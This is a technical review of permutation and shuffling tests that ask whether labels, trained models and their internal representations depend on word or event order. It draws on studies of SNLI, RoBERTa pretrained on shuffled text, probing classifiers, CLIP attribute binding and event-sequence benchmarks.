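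However, word counts give limited privacy. Hessel and Schofield cite work that partly reconstructed texts from their word counts, and the finding by Whitammer and colleagues suggests why this is possible. If the same words can rarely be rearranged into a second message, someone with a good language model may be able to recover the original. Adding random noise to the counts gives stronger protection, but it reduced the F1 score on offensive posts to about 60, compared with 47 for random answers.

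### Measuring order in bits

Accuracy changes only when a model's top choice changes, so it can miss a loss of confidence. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a finer measure. V-usable information is the amount of information about the label Y that a given family of models, V, can extract from the input X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

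H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any model in the family can reach without seeing the input. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average with the input. To estimate them, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune BERT once on empty inputs and once on real ones, then compare the two models on new examples. The difference for a single example is its pointwise information:

log₂ p(correct label | input) − log₂ p(correct label | empty input).

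Suppose there are three equally common labels, so the model without the input gives each a probability of 1/3. If the model with the input gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example's value is log₂(0.9 × 3), or about 1.43 bits. The maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the model with the input gives the correct label only 0.2, the value is about −0.74 bits, because the input lowered the correct label's probability.

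Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again on shuffled inputs from SNLI, an inference dataset, to measure how much is lost without word order. They averaged the pointwise information over the examples with each label.

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.188 bits | 1.064 bits | 1.309 bits |
| Shuffled text | 1.130 bits | 0.984 bits | 1.224 bits |
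| Hypothesis only | 0.573 bits | 0.553 bits | 0.585 bits |

Shuffling removed between 0.06 and 0.09 bits per example, so about 94% of the information that BERT could use remained.

The difference could also have been negative. Processing the input can't increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information by putting the information in a form that the models can handle. Decrypting a text is an extreme case. Shuffling can also increase usable information for a limited family of models. For example, if the classifiers read only the first word of a review and every review begins with "the", the original texts give them no usable information. After shuffling, the first word is sometimes "thrilling" or "dull", so usable information rises above zero.

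For the same reason, a small loss from shuffling does not prove that the label is independent of order. The models may be unable to use order well. BERT extracts about 1.2 bits per example from ordinary SNLI text, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three equally common labels. Some of the gap comes from ambiguous or wrong labels, but some could be information in the word order that a better model would extract.

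The last row of the table shows that BERT gets nearly half of its usable information from the hypothesis alone, even though the label describes a relation between two sentences. Other researchers had already traced this to the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, whose word choices often reveal the label. So the bag is nearly sufficient in SNLI partly because of how people built the dataset, and it might be less sufficient in an inference dataset without these cues.

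### Bank records, hospital data and recommendations

Labels that depend little on order are also common outside language. *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on ten datasets of timed records, such as card transactions, hospital measurements and website visits. Each sequence has one label, for example whether a patient died or a customer's age group.

They ran two kinds of shuffling test. In the first, they trained models on ordered data and shuffled only the test events, leaving the last event in place. In the second, they took the best settings for a GRU, a type of recurrent network, removed the timestamps, and retrained it with and without shuffling the events. The table shows the change in the GRU's score relative to its original result. The score is accuracy for some datasets and, for others, ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases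 above negative ones.

| Dataset | Label | Only test events shuffled | Retrained without timestamps | Retrained without timestamps on shuffled events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBD | Bank client's purchases | −0.10% | −0.89% | −0.96% |
| Retail | Customer's age group | −2.25% | 0.00% | +0.50% |
| Age | Customer's age group | −1.15% | −0.44% | +0.62% |
| Taobao | Whether a purchase follows | −0.67% | −3.85% | −1.54% |
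| BPI17 | Whether a loan offer is accepted | −4.46% | 0.00% | −0.45% |
| PhysioNet 2012 | Patient's death | −1.49% | 0.00% | −0.22% |
| MIMIC-III | Patient's death | −4.24% | −0.27% | −1.25% |
| Pendulum | Air resistance (simulated) | −76.09% | −59.43% | −63.87% |
| ArabicDigits | Digit | −46.88% | +0.04% | −1.28% |
| ElectricDevices | Type of device | −69.46% | 0.00% | −16.00% |

On the seven real-world event datasets, retraining on shuffled events lowered the score by at most 1.54%. For the customer age groups, the average score rose slightly, and Osin and colleagues speculate that shuffling works like extra training data. ElectricDevices is the clearest example of a label that depends on order. Removing the timestamps from Pendulum eliminates most of the score even when the events stay in order, so its label depends mainly on timing.

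The two tests gave very different results on ArabicDigits. The GRU lost nearly half its accuracy when it was trained on ordered events and tested on shuffled ones, but almost none when both training and test events were shuffled. The ordinary model therefore relied heavily on order even though the label barely required it. A small network that received only summary statistics of each sequence scored 76.0%, compared with 97.5% for the GRU. Most of that gap came from information that the summary discarded and the bag contains, rather than from order, since the GRU trained on shuffled events still scored about 96%.

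What counts as an element also matters. In the first test, each event kept its timestamp when it moved. Shuffling therefore did not hurt the performance on Pendulum of a transformer whose tuned settings included no position embeddings, because the order could still be recovered from the timestamps.

Recommendation datasets vary more widely in how much order matters. In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) trained two models on 15 datasets to predict the next item a person would choose, then shuffled the test users' histories. Next-item prediction is not a global label, so one would expect it to depend more on order. It did on two music datasets, where NDCG, a score that rewards putting the right item near the top of a list, fell by 92% and 96% for the two models on 30Music and by 70% and 82% on Zvuk. On Yelp, Gowalla, Foursquare and RetailRocket, neither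 model's NDCG fell by more than 8%. Yet 25 of the 130 conference papers the team surveyed used Yelp data to evaluate systems meant to exploit order.

Because Klenitskiy and colleagues did not retrain the models, these figures depend on the trained models as well as the data. On Foursquare, one model recommended the same items after shuffling as before, but its score was barely a quarter of the other model's, so it may have learned little from the histories. The figures also depend on how the data is cleaned. On a dataset of video-game purchases, one model's loss shrank from 38% to 6% when the researchers stopped removing rarely chosen games and users with short histories.

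### An episode's goal and its next action

*Compositional Benchmark Synthesis for Hierarchical Human Action Recognition* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of prediction within the same data. Its benchmark of human behaviour contains 15,002 episodes assembled from an existing collection of short recordings of single actions. For each episode, a program picks one of eight goals, such as a morning routine, then two to five smaller intentions that belong to it, then activities for each intention, and finally one or two clips for each activity. All the clips in an episode come from the same performer. A set of preferences determines the order of the parts, for example that approaching someone comes before greeting them.

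To test whether order matters, the researchers shuffled the intentions within each episode, the activities within each intention and the actions within each activity. This keeps the grouping intact, so it removes less information than reducing an episode to a bag would. The F1 score for predicting the goal fell by 0.3 points for one transformer, 1.4 for another and 1.3 for a model that sees only a bag of actions. Order cannot affect that last model, so its drop gives an idea of how much scores vary between training runs. The researchers describe all twelve changes, including those for actions and activities, as within one standard deviation of zero, but four are larger by their own figures. None of those four concerns the goal.

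In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026), the same team measured how predictable the next action is. Without any context, the next action has an entropy of 5.21 bits, equivalent to a choice among 37 equally likely actions. Knowing the previous action lowers the entropy to 3.51 bits, equivalent to about 11 actions. The episodes therefore have a strong sequential structure that is not needed to determine the goal label.

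Bayes' rule explains how both results can hold:

P(goal | bag, order) = P(goal | bag) × P(order | bag, goal) / P(order | bag).

If the program arranges the same parts in the same way whatever the goal, the last two probabilities are equal and cancel out. Order then adds no information about the goal beyond what is already in the bag. But some orders can still be far more common than others, which makes the next action easier to predict.

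The team also compared a bag model with a transformer that reads actions in order, giving both the correct names of the actions in the first half of each episode. The bag model identified the goal in 77.3% of cases and the transformer in 75.9%. The transformer was better at predicting the next action, scoring 38.6% against the bag model's 34.9%. A table of which action usually follows the last one scored 26.3%. The bag model did well even on the next action because knowing what someone has done so far narrows down both the goal and what remains to be done.

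In the first paper, where models had to recognise the actions from recorded features, the bag model scored 56.3 on the goal, while the other models scored between 70.7 and 75.4. Order hardly affected the goal, so it cannot explain most of this gap. The bag model was also much worse at recognising single actions, which probably explains part of the gap.

These results show that sequential data can have labels that don't depend on order, but they are limited evidence about real behaviour because the researchers composed the episodes artificially. They describe the flexible order as a design choice, not a discovery about human intentions. In real life, order may help distinguish intentions. Someone who takes off a jacket and later puts it on may be visiting a friend, while someone who does the reverse may have gone out for a walk.

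### When the bag stops being enough

Defenders of the first view can accept all of this and still object that people build classifiers to use on more than a benchmark. This objection is weak for coarse labels such as topic, because a topic classifier that ignores order should keep working on new articles. It is much stronger when a classifier can ignore order and still score well only because few test inputs require it. Those inputs may be common elsewhere, and people who want to fool a classifier can write them deliberately.

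Negation is an example. The averaging network of Iyyer and colleagues learned to treat "not" as a sign of a negative review, which it usually was in their data, so the network labelled "the movie was not bad" negative. A recursive network with access to the sentence's structure made the same mistake. On 48 positive sentences that contained both a negation and "but", the recursive network rated 20 correctly and the averaging network 18. Access to structure helped little when the training data so rarely required it.

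Hate speech that a classifier misses can do harm. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words carry 0.490 of the 0.724 bits of information that BERT can extract from one widely used hate-speech dataset. A classifier can score well on that dataset by matching words, but they warn that it may miss subtler abuse.

The behaviour benchmark includes a test of this kind, with episodes that combine familiar intentions and goals in ways absent from training. On these episodes, the bag model's accuracy in predicting the next action fell from 34.9% to 25.4%, while the transformer's fell from 38.6% to 35.1%. Order thus added less than four points on familiar combinations but almost ten on new ones. Order did not reduce the drop in accuracy for the goal, which was about 24 points for both models.

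A model can also do well on a benchmark without the knowledge of word order that other tasks need. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) studied language models trained on shuffled sentences, some of which do nearly as well on GLUE as ordinary ones. They found that a variety of language tasks outside GLUE do require knowledge of word order, often more than the models could learn through fine-tuning.

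## The view that models represent order even when shuffling leaves their answers unchanged

A shuffling experiment measures a model's answer, which carries far less information than the representation behind it. The base version of RoBERTa represents each element of its input with a vector of 768 numbers. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier reads its answer from one such vector, h. Its final layer computes two scores, w₁·h and w₂·h, and picks the label with the higher one. If shuffling the words changes the vector by δ, the gap between the scores changes by

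(w₁ − w₂)·δ.

The vector can move in 767 independent directions without affecting this gap. When the gap does change, the label stays the same unless the other score becomes the higher one. A classifier can therefore have detailed information about word order in its vectors and still give every arrangement the same label. On the third view this is common, so a failed permutation test shows what a model needs for one task but not everything it has learned.

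To examine what a model represents beyond its answers, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, on the trained model's internal vectors without changing the model. If the probe can predict which of two words came first, the vectors must contain some information about order, provided that the probe could not have got the answer elsewhere.

### An early probe for word order

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether sentence vectors encode word order. They trained a probe to decide which of two words came first in a sentence, given the vectors for the sentence and both words. Guessing would score 50%. The probe reached 91% with sentence vectors from an LSTM trained to compress and reconstruct Wikipedia sentences.

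The probe reached 70% accuracy with an average of word vectors, although an average contains no information about order. It was mostly using the tendency of some English words to come before others. When Adi and colleagues removed the averaged vector and gave the probe only the two words, accuracy fell by only about three points. Removing the LSTM's sentence vector lowered accuracy much more.

The researchers then fed scrambled sentences to the same encoders, so the probe could no longer rely on typical English word order. Its accuracy dropped to chance for the averages but only slightly for the LSTM. The LSTM's vectors therefore recorded word order, even in sequences unlike anything in its training data.

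Another control tests whether a probe is only memorising words. Researchers give each word a random label and train the same probe to predict it, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. A probe that does well on random labels could also have done well on the real task by memorising words.

### Predicting missing words in scrambled sentences

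Having a model predict missing words tests its sensitivity to word order without a probe. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* hid one content word per sentence and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole word. The table gives the accuracy of XLM-R, a multilingual model related to RoBERTa. In the "heads swapped" condition, words swap places with their grammatical dependents, such as a verb with its object.

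| Language | Original order | Content words shuffled | Heads swapped | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 16.6% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| German | 33.8% | 19.5% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 1.3% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 2.5% |

Even with five guesses per word, accuracy on fully shuffled text was at most 6.7%. The two middle columns are not directly comparable, because swapping heads moved 46% of the words in English, while shuffling content words moved only 16%.

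These losses are far larger than those Pham and colleagues found on most GLUE tasks. The words of a sentence usually reveal its topic or sentiment, but not which word belongs in a particular gap. Scrambling the sentence also moved the gap, so its new neighbours no longer indicated whether it needed a noun or a verb.

Accuracy may have collapsed partly because the encoders weren't trained on shuffled text, and retraining them on it might recover some of the loss, as it did for the recurrent network that classified spoken digits. But the encoders clearly respond to order, at least before fine-tuning on a task that doesn't require it.

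### RoBERTa pretrained on shuffled sentences

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sensitivity to word order helps with classification. The researchers pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on books and English Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that none kept its place. In other versions, they kept some runs of two, three or four words together. They then fine-tuned every model on unshuffled task data.

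They also pretrained a network without position embeddings on normal text, and a second network on words drawn at random according to their frequency. The table shows accuracy on five GLUE tasks and on PAWS, in which a model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. Many PAWS sentences were made by swapping words, so that overlap in vocabulary would be a poor guide to the answer.

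| Pretraining | Duplicate questions | MultiNLI | QNLI | RTE | Film reviews | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 91.25% | 86.08% | 92.45% | 73.62% | 93.75% | 94.49% |
| Shuffled, four-word runs kept | 91.39% | 83.79% | 91.65% | 70.94% | 92.46% | 94.26% |
| Shuffled word by word | 91.01% | 82.64% | 89.05% | 68.48% | 90.41% | 89.69% |
| Natural order, no position embeddings | 87.78% | 63.35% | 77.59% | 54.78% | 83.21% | 57.22% |
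| Random words | 85.57% | 71.93% | 66.94% | 53.70% | 83.17% | 58.59% |
| None | 81.53% | 65.70% | 62.17% | 52.97% | 82.00% | 56.62% |

Shuffling word by word lowered scores by 3.3 points on average. Sinha and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's success comes mostly from learning which words occur together, rather than grammar. The drop was larger on some tasks. On PAWS, for example, the error rate nearly doubled, from 5.5% to 10.3%.

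Removing position embeddings did much more damage than shuffling the pretraining text, partly because this network also lacked position embeddings during fine-tuning. It could never use word order in the PAWS sentences, and it did barely better than a network with no pretraining.

Position embeddings also help show which words belong together. RoBERTa reads passages of up to 512 tokens, which usually contain several sentences, and shuffling the words within each sentence keeps them near one another. When the researchers shuffled words across whole passages instead, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 77.6% on MultiNLI and from 89.1% to 85.0% on QNLI. Both lower scores were still well above those of the network without position embeddings.

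Models may do well after shuffled pretraining because the tasks don't require word order, or because fine-tuning teaches them as much about order as they need. To distinguish these explanations, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning data. On PAWS, which clearly requires word order, the network pretrained on shuffled words scored 89.7% after normal fine-tuning, but only 63.2% when the fine-tuning and test sentences were both shuffled. It must have learned to use order from the PAWS examples. The same shuffling lowered its QNLI score by less than a point.

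Results for networks fine-tuned only on shuffled text also give the third view some support. On MultiNLI, the normally pretrained network scored 83.0% on ordered test sentences and 80.0% on shuffled ones, while the network pretrained on shuffled words scored 79.9% and 79.8%. Film reviews showed the same pattern, with gaps of 3.0 and 0.2 points respectively. Shuffled fine-tuning data could not have taught either network how order relates to the labels, so the first network's advantage on ordered text must come from pretraining. It may produce better word vectors when a sentence resembles its pretraining text, but that is also a form of sensitivity to order.

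### Trained probes and direct tests of grammar

To look for grammar inside the networks, Sinha and colleagues next trained probes to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. On a standard collection of parsed sentences, the probes found the right word 87.0% of the time with the normal network and 79.4% with the one pretrained on shuffled words. They scored 80.1% with the network that had seen only random words, which cannot have learned any grammar from its text.

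Even the small gap disappeared when a more powerful parser replaced the probe. Accuracy was 95.4% for the normal network, 95.9% after shuffled pretraining and 95.8% after pretraining on random words. The parser had evidently learned the grammar from its own training data, so its score was almost useless for judging the network underneath.

The researchers therefore also used tests with no trained probe. They hid a verb and checked whether the network gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. In a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet are", the nearest noun is singular but the verb has to agree with "keys". On sentences with a noun between subject and verb, the normal network chose correctly 91.2% of the time, against 59.0% for the one pretrained on shuffled words. Guessing would score 50%. The network pretrained on text with four-word runs left intact scored only 66.9%.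 A second set of sentences showed a similar gap, 88.1% to 70.7%. A third showed none, but its results varied widely between training runs.

The networks pretrained on shuffled text therefore knew much less grammar than the normal network, but neither the GLUE scores nor the more powerful parser showed this. The GLUE scores are equally poor evidence of what the normal network knew, because its knowledge of grammar raised them by only a few points.

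### Traces of order in shuffled text

Ravishankar and colleagues re-examined the same networks and found several ways in which the shuffled text also kept some information about order.

Shuffled text can still contain information about order, mainly because RoBERTa splits less common words into pieces. For example, "unshuffled" might become "un", "shuff" and "led". Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed side by side in the correct order. A network can therefore predict a missing piece better by looking at the neighbouring positions, and in doing so it learns which positions are neighbours.

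Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training small versions of RoBERTa on text shuffled either before or after it was split into tokens, then measuring how similar the embeddings for different positions were. Only shuffling before splitting produced the regular bands of similarity that the full-sized networks also showed. The researchers attribute these bands to attention between neighbouring positions. The full-sized network pretrained on shuffled words also tended to attend to adjacent tokens from its first layer onwards, unlike the one without position embeddings.

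Shuffling also leaves some local order intact by chance, especially in short sentences. In a completely random shuffle of n different words, a given pair of neighbours stays adjacent and in order with probability 1/n, which is 1/5 for a five-word sentence and 1/25 for a 25-word sentence.

Sentence length is a subtler source of information about position. Some words, such as "thank", often appear in short, formulaic sentences, so a sentence's words help predict where it will end. To isolate this effect, the researchers built artificial text in which short sentences drew 80% of their words from one half of the vocabulary and long sentences drew 80% from the other half. The words were in random order, yet the position embeddings developed a pattern. The pattern disappeared when word choice was unrelated to sentence length.

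Sinha and colleagues had considered a different leak. They had used the same random seed throughout, so sentences of equal length might all have been shuffled the same way, and a network could have learned to undo the shuffle. When they varied the seed across the corpus, most scores hardly changed and the PAWS score rose to 92.0%, so this leak does not explain their results.

The leaked information is much more about which positions are close together than about English grammar. A network that has learned which positions are close during pretraining can use this to learn about word order in fine-tuning, which helps to explain why PAWS scores recovered so well. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) also emphasises, in summarising the dispute, that results depend on whether shuffling comes before or after splitting words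 into subwords.

The unit being shuffled matters in current models too. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the pieces of words in OLMo's written reasoning, its accuracy on competition mathematics dropped to 1.3%, although shuffling whole words had made almost no difference. Shuffling the pieces destroys the words as well as their order, so this result doesn't show that the model needed word order.

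Ravishankar and colleagues also probed the full-sized networks directly. They gave each network normal sentences and trained a simple classifier on 2,000 examples to tell from the final vectors of two words which word came first. The classifier scored 81.5% for the normal network, 66.0% for the one pretrained on shuffled words and 50.4% for the one without position embeddings. The last score suggests that typical English word order did not help this probe, though it had helped the one used by Adi and colleagues. A second probe, which predicted each word's position in the sentence, explained 68% of the variation for the normal network, 60% after shuffled pretraining and 3% without position embeddings.

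The researchers interpret this as substantial knowledge of natural word order, but the probe results don't justify so strong a conclusion. The test sentences were in their normal order, and the network received a position embedding with every word. If the layers preserve those embeddings, a probe can recover the order even when the network has learned nothing about which orders are normal in English.

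Shuffled pretraining lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points across six harder tasks, compared with 3.3 on GLUE. One of the six was WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun or blank refers to. In a typical problem of this kind, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", identifying "he" depends on knowing who did the explaining. The normal network scored 62.9% on WinoGrande and the one pretrained on shuffled words scored 55.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so shuffling removed more than half of the advantage over chance. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, the F1 score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. Both tasks had been filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues.

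### Nouns in unlikely roles

In many sentences, like the one about the horse and the grass, you can tell who did what from the words alone. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) therefore looks separately at sentences in which the words suggest the wrong answer, such as "The onion chopped the chef".

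They trained probes to decide whether a noun was the subject or object of its verb, with a separate probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2, an early language model that writes text from left to right. They used 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences as training data. They also trained a probe on the fixed word vectors that enter the network, before any position information is added. They classed a noun as typical if this probe gave its actual role the higher probability, and as atypical otherwise.

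For typical nouns, the probes were accurate at every layer. For atypical nouns, they were usually wrong in the early layers and became accurate only after the middle of the network. Typical nouns are much more common, so the average accuracy over all nouns was high throughout and did not show this change.

This still doesn't prove that the later layers used order, because the other words in the sentence might have indicated the noun's role. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore swapped the subject and object of real sentences to create minimal pairs. In the later layers, the probes classified the same noun correctly in both versions. An encoder that ignored order would have produced the same vector for "onion" whether the onion was chopping or being chopped.

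A probe might also succeed with a crude rule, such as treating whichever noun comes first as the subject. To test this, the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, which kept each noun in roughly the same position. Probes trained and tested on these sentences did little better than chance on atypical nouns. The vectors for normal sentences therefore reflect more about word order than whether a noun comes early or late.

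When Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns in QNLI questions, their classifiers kept most of their answers. The probe results suggest that the pretrained network those classifiers were built on may well have distinguished the two versions. They don't prove it, though, because the probed networks had not been fine-tuned for QNLI, and fine-tuning can change what a network represents.

### CLIP within and across images and text

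The third view may also explain some of CLIP's failures. If CLIP confuses two captions, its text encoder or its image encoder might have lost the relevant information, or both might encode it in forms that don't match.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, distinguished between these possibilities using computer-generated scenes of two objects. One dataset has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and another has twelve kinds of animal in eight colours. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". It scored between 50% and 58% on the study's three datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

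The researchers then trained a linear probe for each kind of object to read its colour from a single vector, using only images or only captions. With eight colours, guessing scores about 12%. The probes reached 96% accuracy for images and 100% for captions on the scenes with simple shapes, and 95% and 100% on the animals. The test scenes combined objects in ways not seen in training. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that each encoder does link colours to objects and that the information is lost when the encoders' outputs are compared.

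Their own control makes this less clear for text. They trained new encoders from scratch to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, so the 100% on CLIP's captions should be compared with 85% rather than 12%. Similarly, in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), probes on untrained encoders identified coloured objects with 60% accuracy from captions and 71% from images, against 100% and 96% for CLIP. A large network mixes its inputs in so many ways that a probe can often recover combinations that training never encouraged the network to represent.

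In another experiment, a linear classifier had to tell whether a scene full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while accuracy at matching the images with captions stayed at chance. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as evidence that the image encoder links colours to shapes. But a bag with exact counts of each colour and each shape would also be enough, because the red sphere makes red objects outnumber cubes.

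The strongest evidence comes from an attempt to repair the comparison. CLIP scores an image and a caption by multiplying their vectors, i·t. The researchers inserted a matrix A and scored them by

i·(At)

instead. They trained only A, using captions with exchanged attributes as wrong answers, and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy in choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on the simple shapes and from 50% to 94% on the animals. A linear map can't add information that the text vector lacks, so both vectors must already have contained enough to match colours with objects.

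On photographs, the same method raised CLIP's score on the relation test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues from 63% to 82%, about as high as fine-tuning the whole model did. As with fine-tuning, part of the gain might have come from learning to favour natural-sounding captions regardless of the image. The artificial captions avoid this problem because they are equally plausible with their colours exchanged. When the researchers trained the matrix on real captions without the altered ones, the relation score was only 59%.

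Uselis and colleagues investigated why the two encoders fail to match without help. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object:

scene ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere).

This sum is still a bag, but its elements are whole objects rather than separate colours and shapes, so a red cube and blue sphere have a different sum from a blue cube and red sphere. The researchers could also edit a scene by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. For CLIP, probes identified the edited scene correctly in at least 94% of cases when the researchers estimated the object vectors from two-object scenes.

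However, the vector for each object was hard to predict from its colour and shape. When the researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of colours and shapes, the predictions worked for individual colours and shapes but mostly failed for new combinations. For image encoders, accuracy on new combinations never exceeded 20%. If each encoder represents combinations in its own irregular way, there is little reason to expect the two to match on unfamiliar ones. This problem did not affect the matrix A, because its test scenes contained new pairings of objects from its training scenes.

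Models that compare two separate vectors can avoid this failure. Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers with the same two-encoder design on artificial scenes, and the models learned to recognise objects that had never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training increased from 30% to 40%.

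### Information that a probe can read but a model does not use

Even a well-controlled probe only shows that information is present. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. One method, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* attributes to Elazar and colleagues, is to find the direction a probe relies on, remove it from the vectors and measure how much the model's performance falls.

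The information a probe can read from a model often differs from the information the model uses to answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the internal vectors of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The features the probe relied on overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answers changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

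Vectors can also affect a model's answer when a probe can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the objects' vectors, but changing those vectors no longer affected the answer.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). This task depends entirely on order, because each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Yet accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed the directions that encoded depth, or when they removed a few directions that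 encoded distance.

The models depended instead on a single attention link from each closing bracket to its partner. Blocking that link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4. Sharma and colleagues found signs that depth and distance help the model form the link, so the models may still have used the information that a probe could read. But a probe for depth would have given the wrong idea of how these models track order.

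By this standard, the evidence that models represent order varies in strength. The collapse in predicting missing words shows that encoders use order, and the matrix A shows that CLIP's encoders contain information that its usual comparison doesn't use. The onion and chef probes show only that BERT's vectors distinguish subjects from objects. A classifier built on BERT could still fail to use this distinction and would then give the same wrong answers as if the information were missing, although retraining a small part of the model might correct them.

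## What a permutation test can and cannot show

Researchers use permutation tests to answer three questions: whether the order of a sequence carries information about its label, whether a trained model relies on order, and whether the model's internal vectors encode order. The answers can differ within one dataset. For example, the network that Osin and colleagues trained on spoken digits relied heavily on order, although predicting the label hardly required it.

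Each question needs its own procedure.

| Question | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does order carry information about the label? | Retrain the same kind of model on shuffled data and compare its accuracy with the original model's | A weak model may miss information that is there |
| Does this trained model rely on order? | Leave the model as it is and compare its answers to original and rearranged inputs | Rearranged inputs may confuse the model for other reasons |
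| Do the model's vectors contain order? | Train a probe with suitable controls, or change the vectors and see whether the answer changes | A probe may get its answer from something other than order |

Shuffling the test inputs can sometimes also show that a network's vectors depend on input order. The network computes its answer from these vectors, so if shuffling changes the answer, the vectors must have changed too. An unchanged answer is no evidence that the vectors stayed the same.

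Researchers can also ask a language model about order directly. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models read the detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and judged which of two passages had come first. They might have inferred this from the plot, so the study also used a version of the novel shuffled in blocks of four sentences. The models could still tell which passage they had read first.

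### Shuffling in training, at test time or both

Retrained shuffling removes order before a model can learn from it. If each sequence gets its own random permutation, chosen without regard to the label, then

P(label | shuffled sequence) = P(label | bag).

A model trained and tested on shuffled sequences has the same accuracy ceiling as a classifier that sees only how many times each token occurs. Its test inputs also resemble its training data. If it is as accurate as a model trained on the original sequences, order adds nothing that this kind of model can use.

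*Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) applies this reasoning to a classifier that separates ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. The classifier reads a series of measurements taken as each sentence unfolds. Many of the unambiguous sentences contain the word "that", so the classifier might have been detecting the word's effect on the measurements, wherever it occurred. If so, a classifier retrained on shuffled measurements should do about as well as the original.

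An order-free baseline is a useful addition to a permutation test, because a complicated model may use order badly. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) predicted emergency hospital admissions among people aged 65 or over, with 570,125 patients in the training data. A network that received the sequence and timing of medical events reached a ROC AUC of 0.702 on new patients, where guessing would score 0.5. A logistic regression that received mainly age, sex, conditions and medicines reached 0.733. If shuffling made the network's predictions worse, that would show that the network relied on order, but not that predicting admissions this well requires it, since the regression did better without the sequence. However, some of the conditions given to the regression depended on dates, such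 as tobacco use within five years.

Researchers can also train a model on shuffled data and test it on ordered data to see whether an order-free rule works on ordinary inputs. If the model does better on ordered inputs than on shuffled ones, the advantage must come from something other than the shuffled training data, usually pretraining, as it did for Sinha and colleagues' normally pretrained RoBERTa.

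Testing a model on ordered text after training it on shuffled text is milder than the usual test, in which a model trained on ordered data is given shuffled inputs. A random shuffle is as likely to produce the original order as any other, so an ordered sentence is an ordinary case for a model trained on shuffled text. In the usual test, the shuffled sentences are mostly unlike anything in the training data.

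### One permutation for all examples or a new one for each

Some studies apply a single permutation, π, to every example in a dataset. If the third measurement moves to the tenth place in one example, it moves there in all of them. Anyone who knows π can undo it, so

P(label | π(sequence)) = P(label | sequence).

A fixed permutation removes no information about the label, because it separates neighbouring values but moves each value to the same new position in every example. If a model retrained on the permuted inputs loses accuracy, it does so because its design makes the information harder to find in the new arrangement. Using a different random permutation for each example removes the information carried by values' positions as well as by their neighbours.

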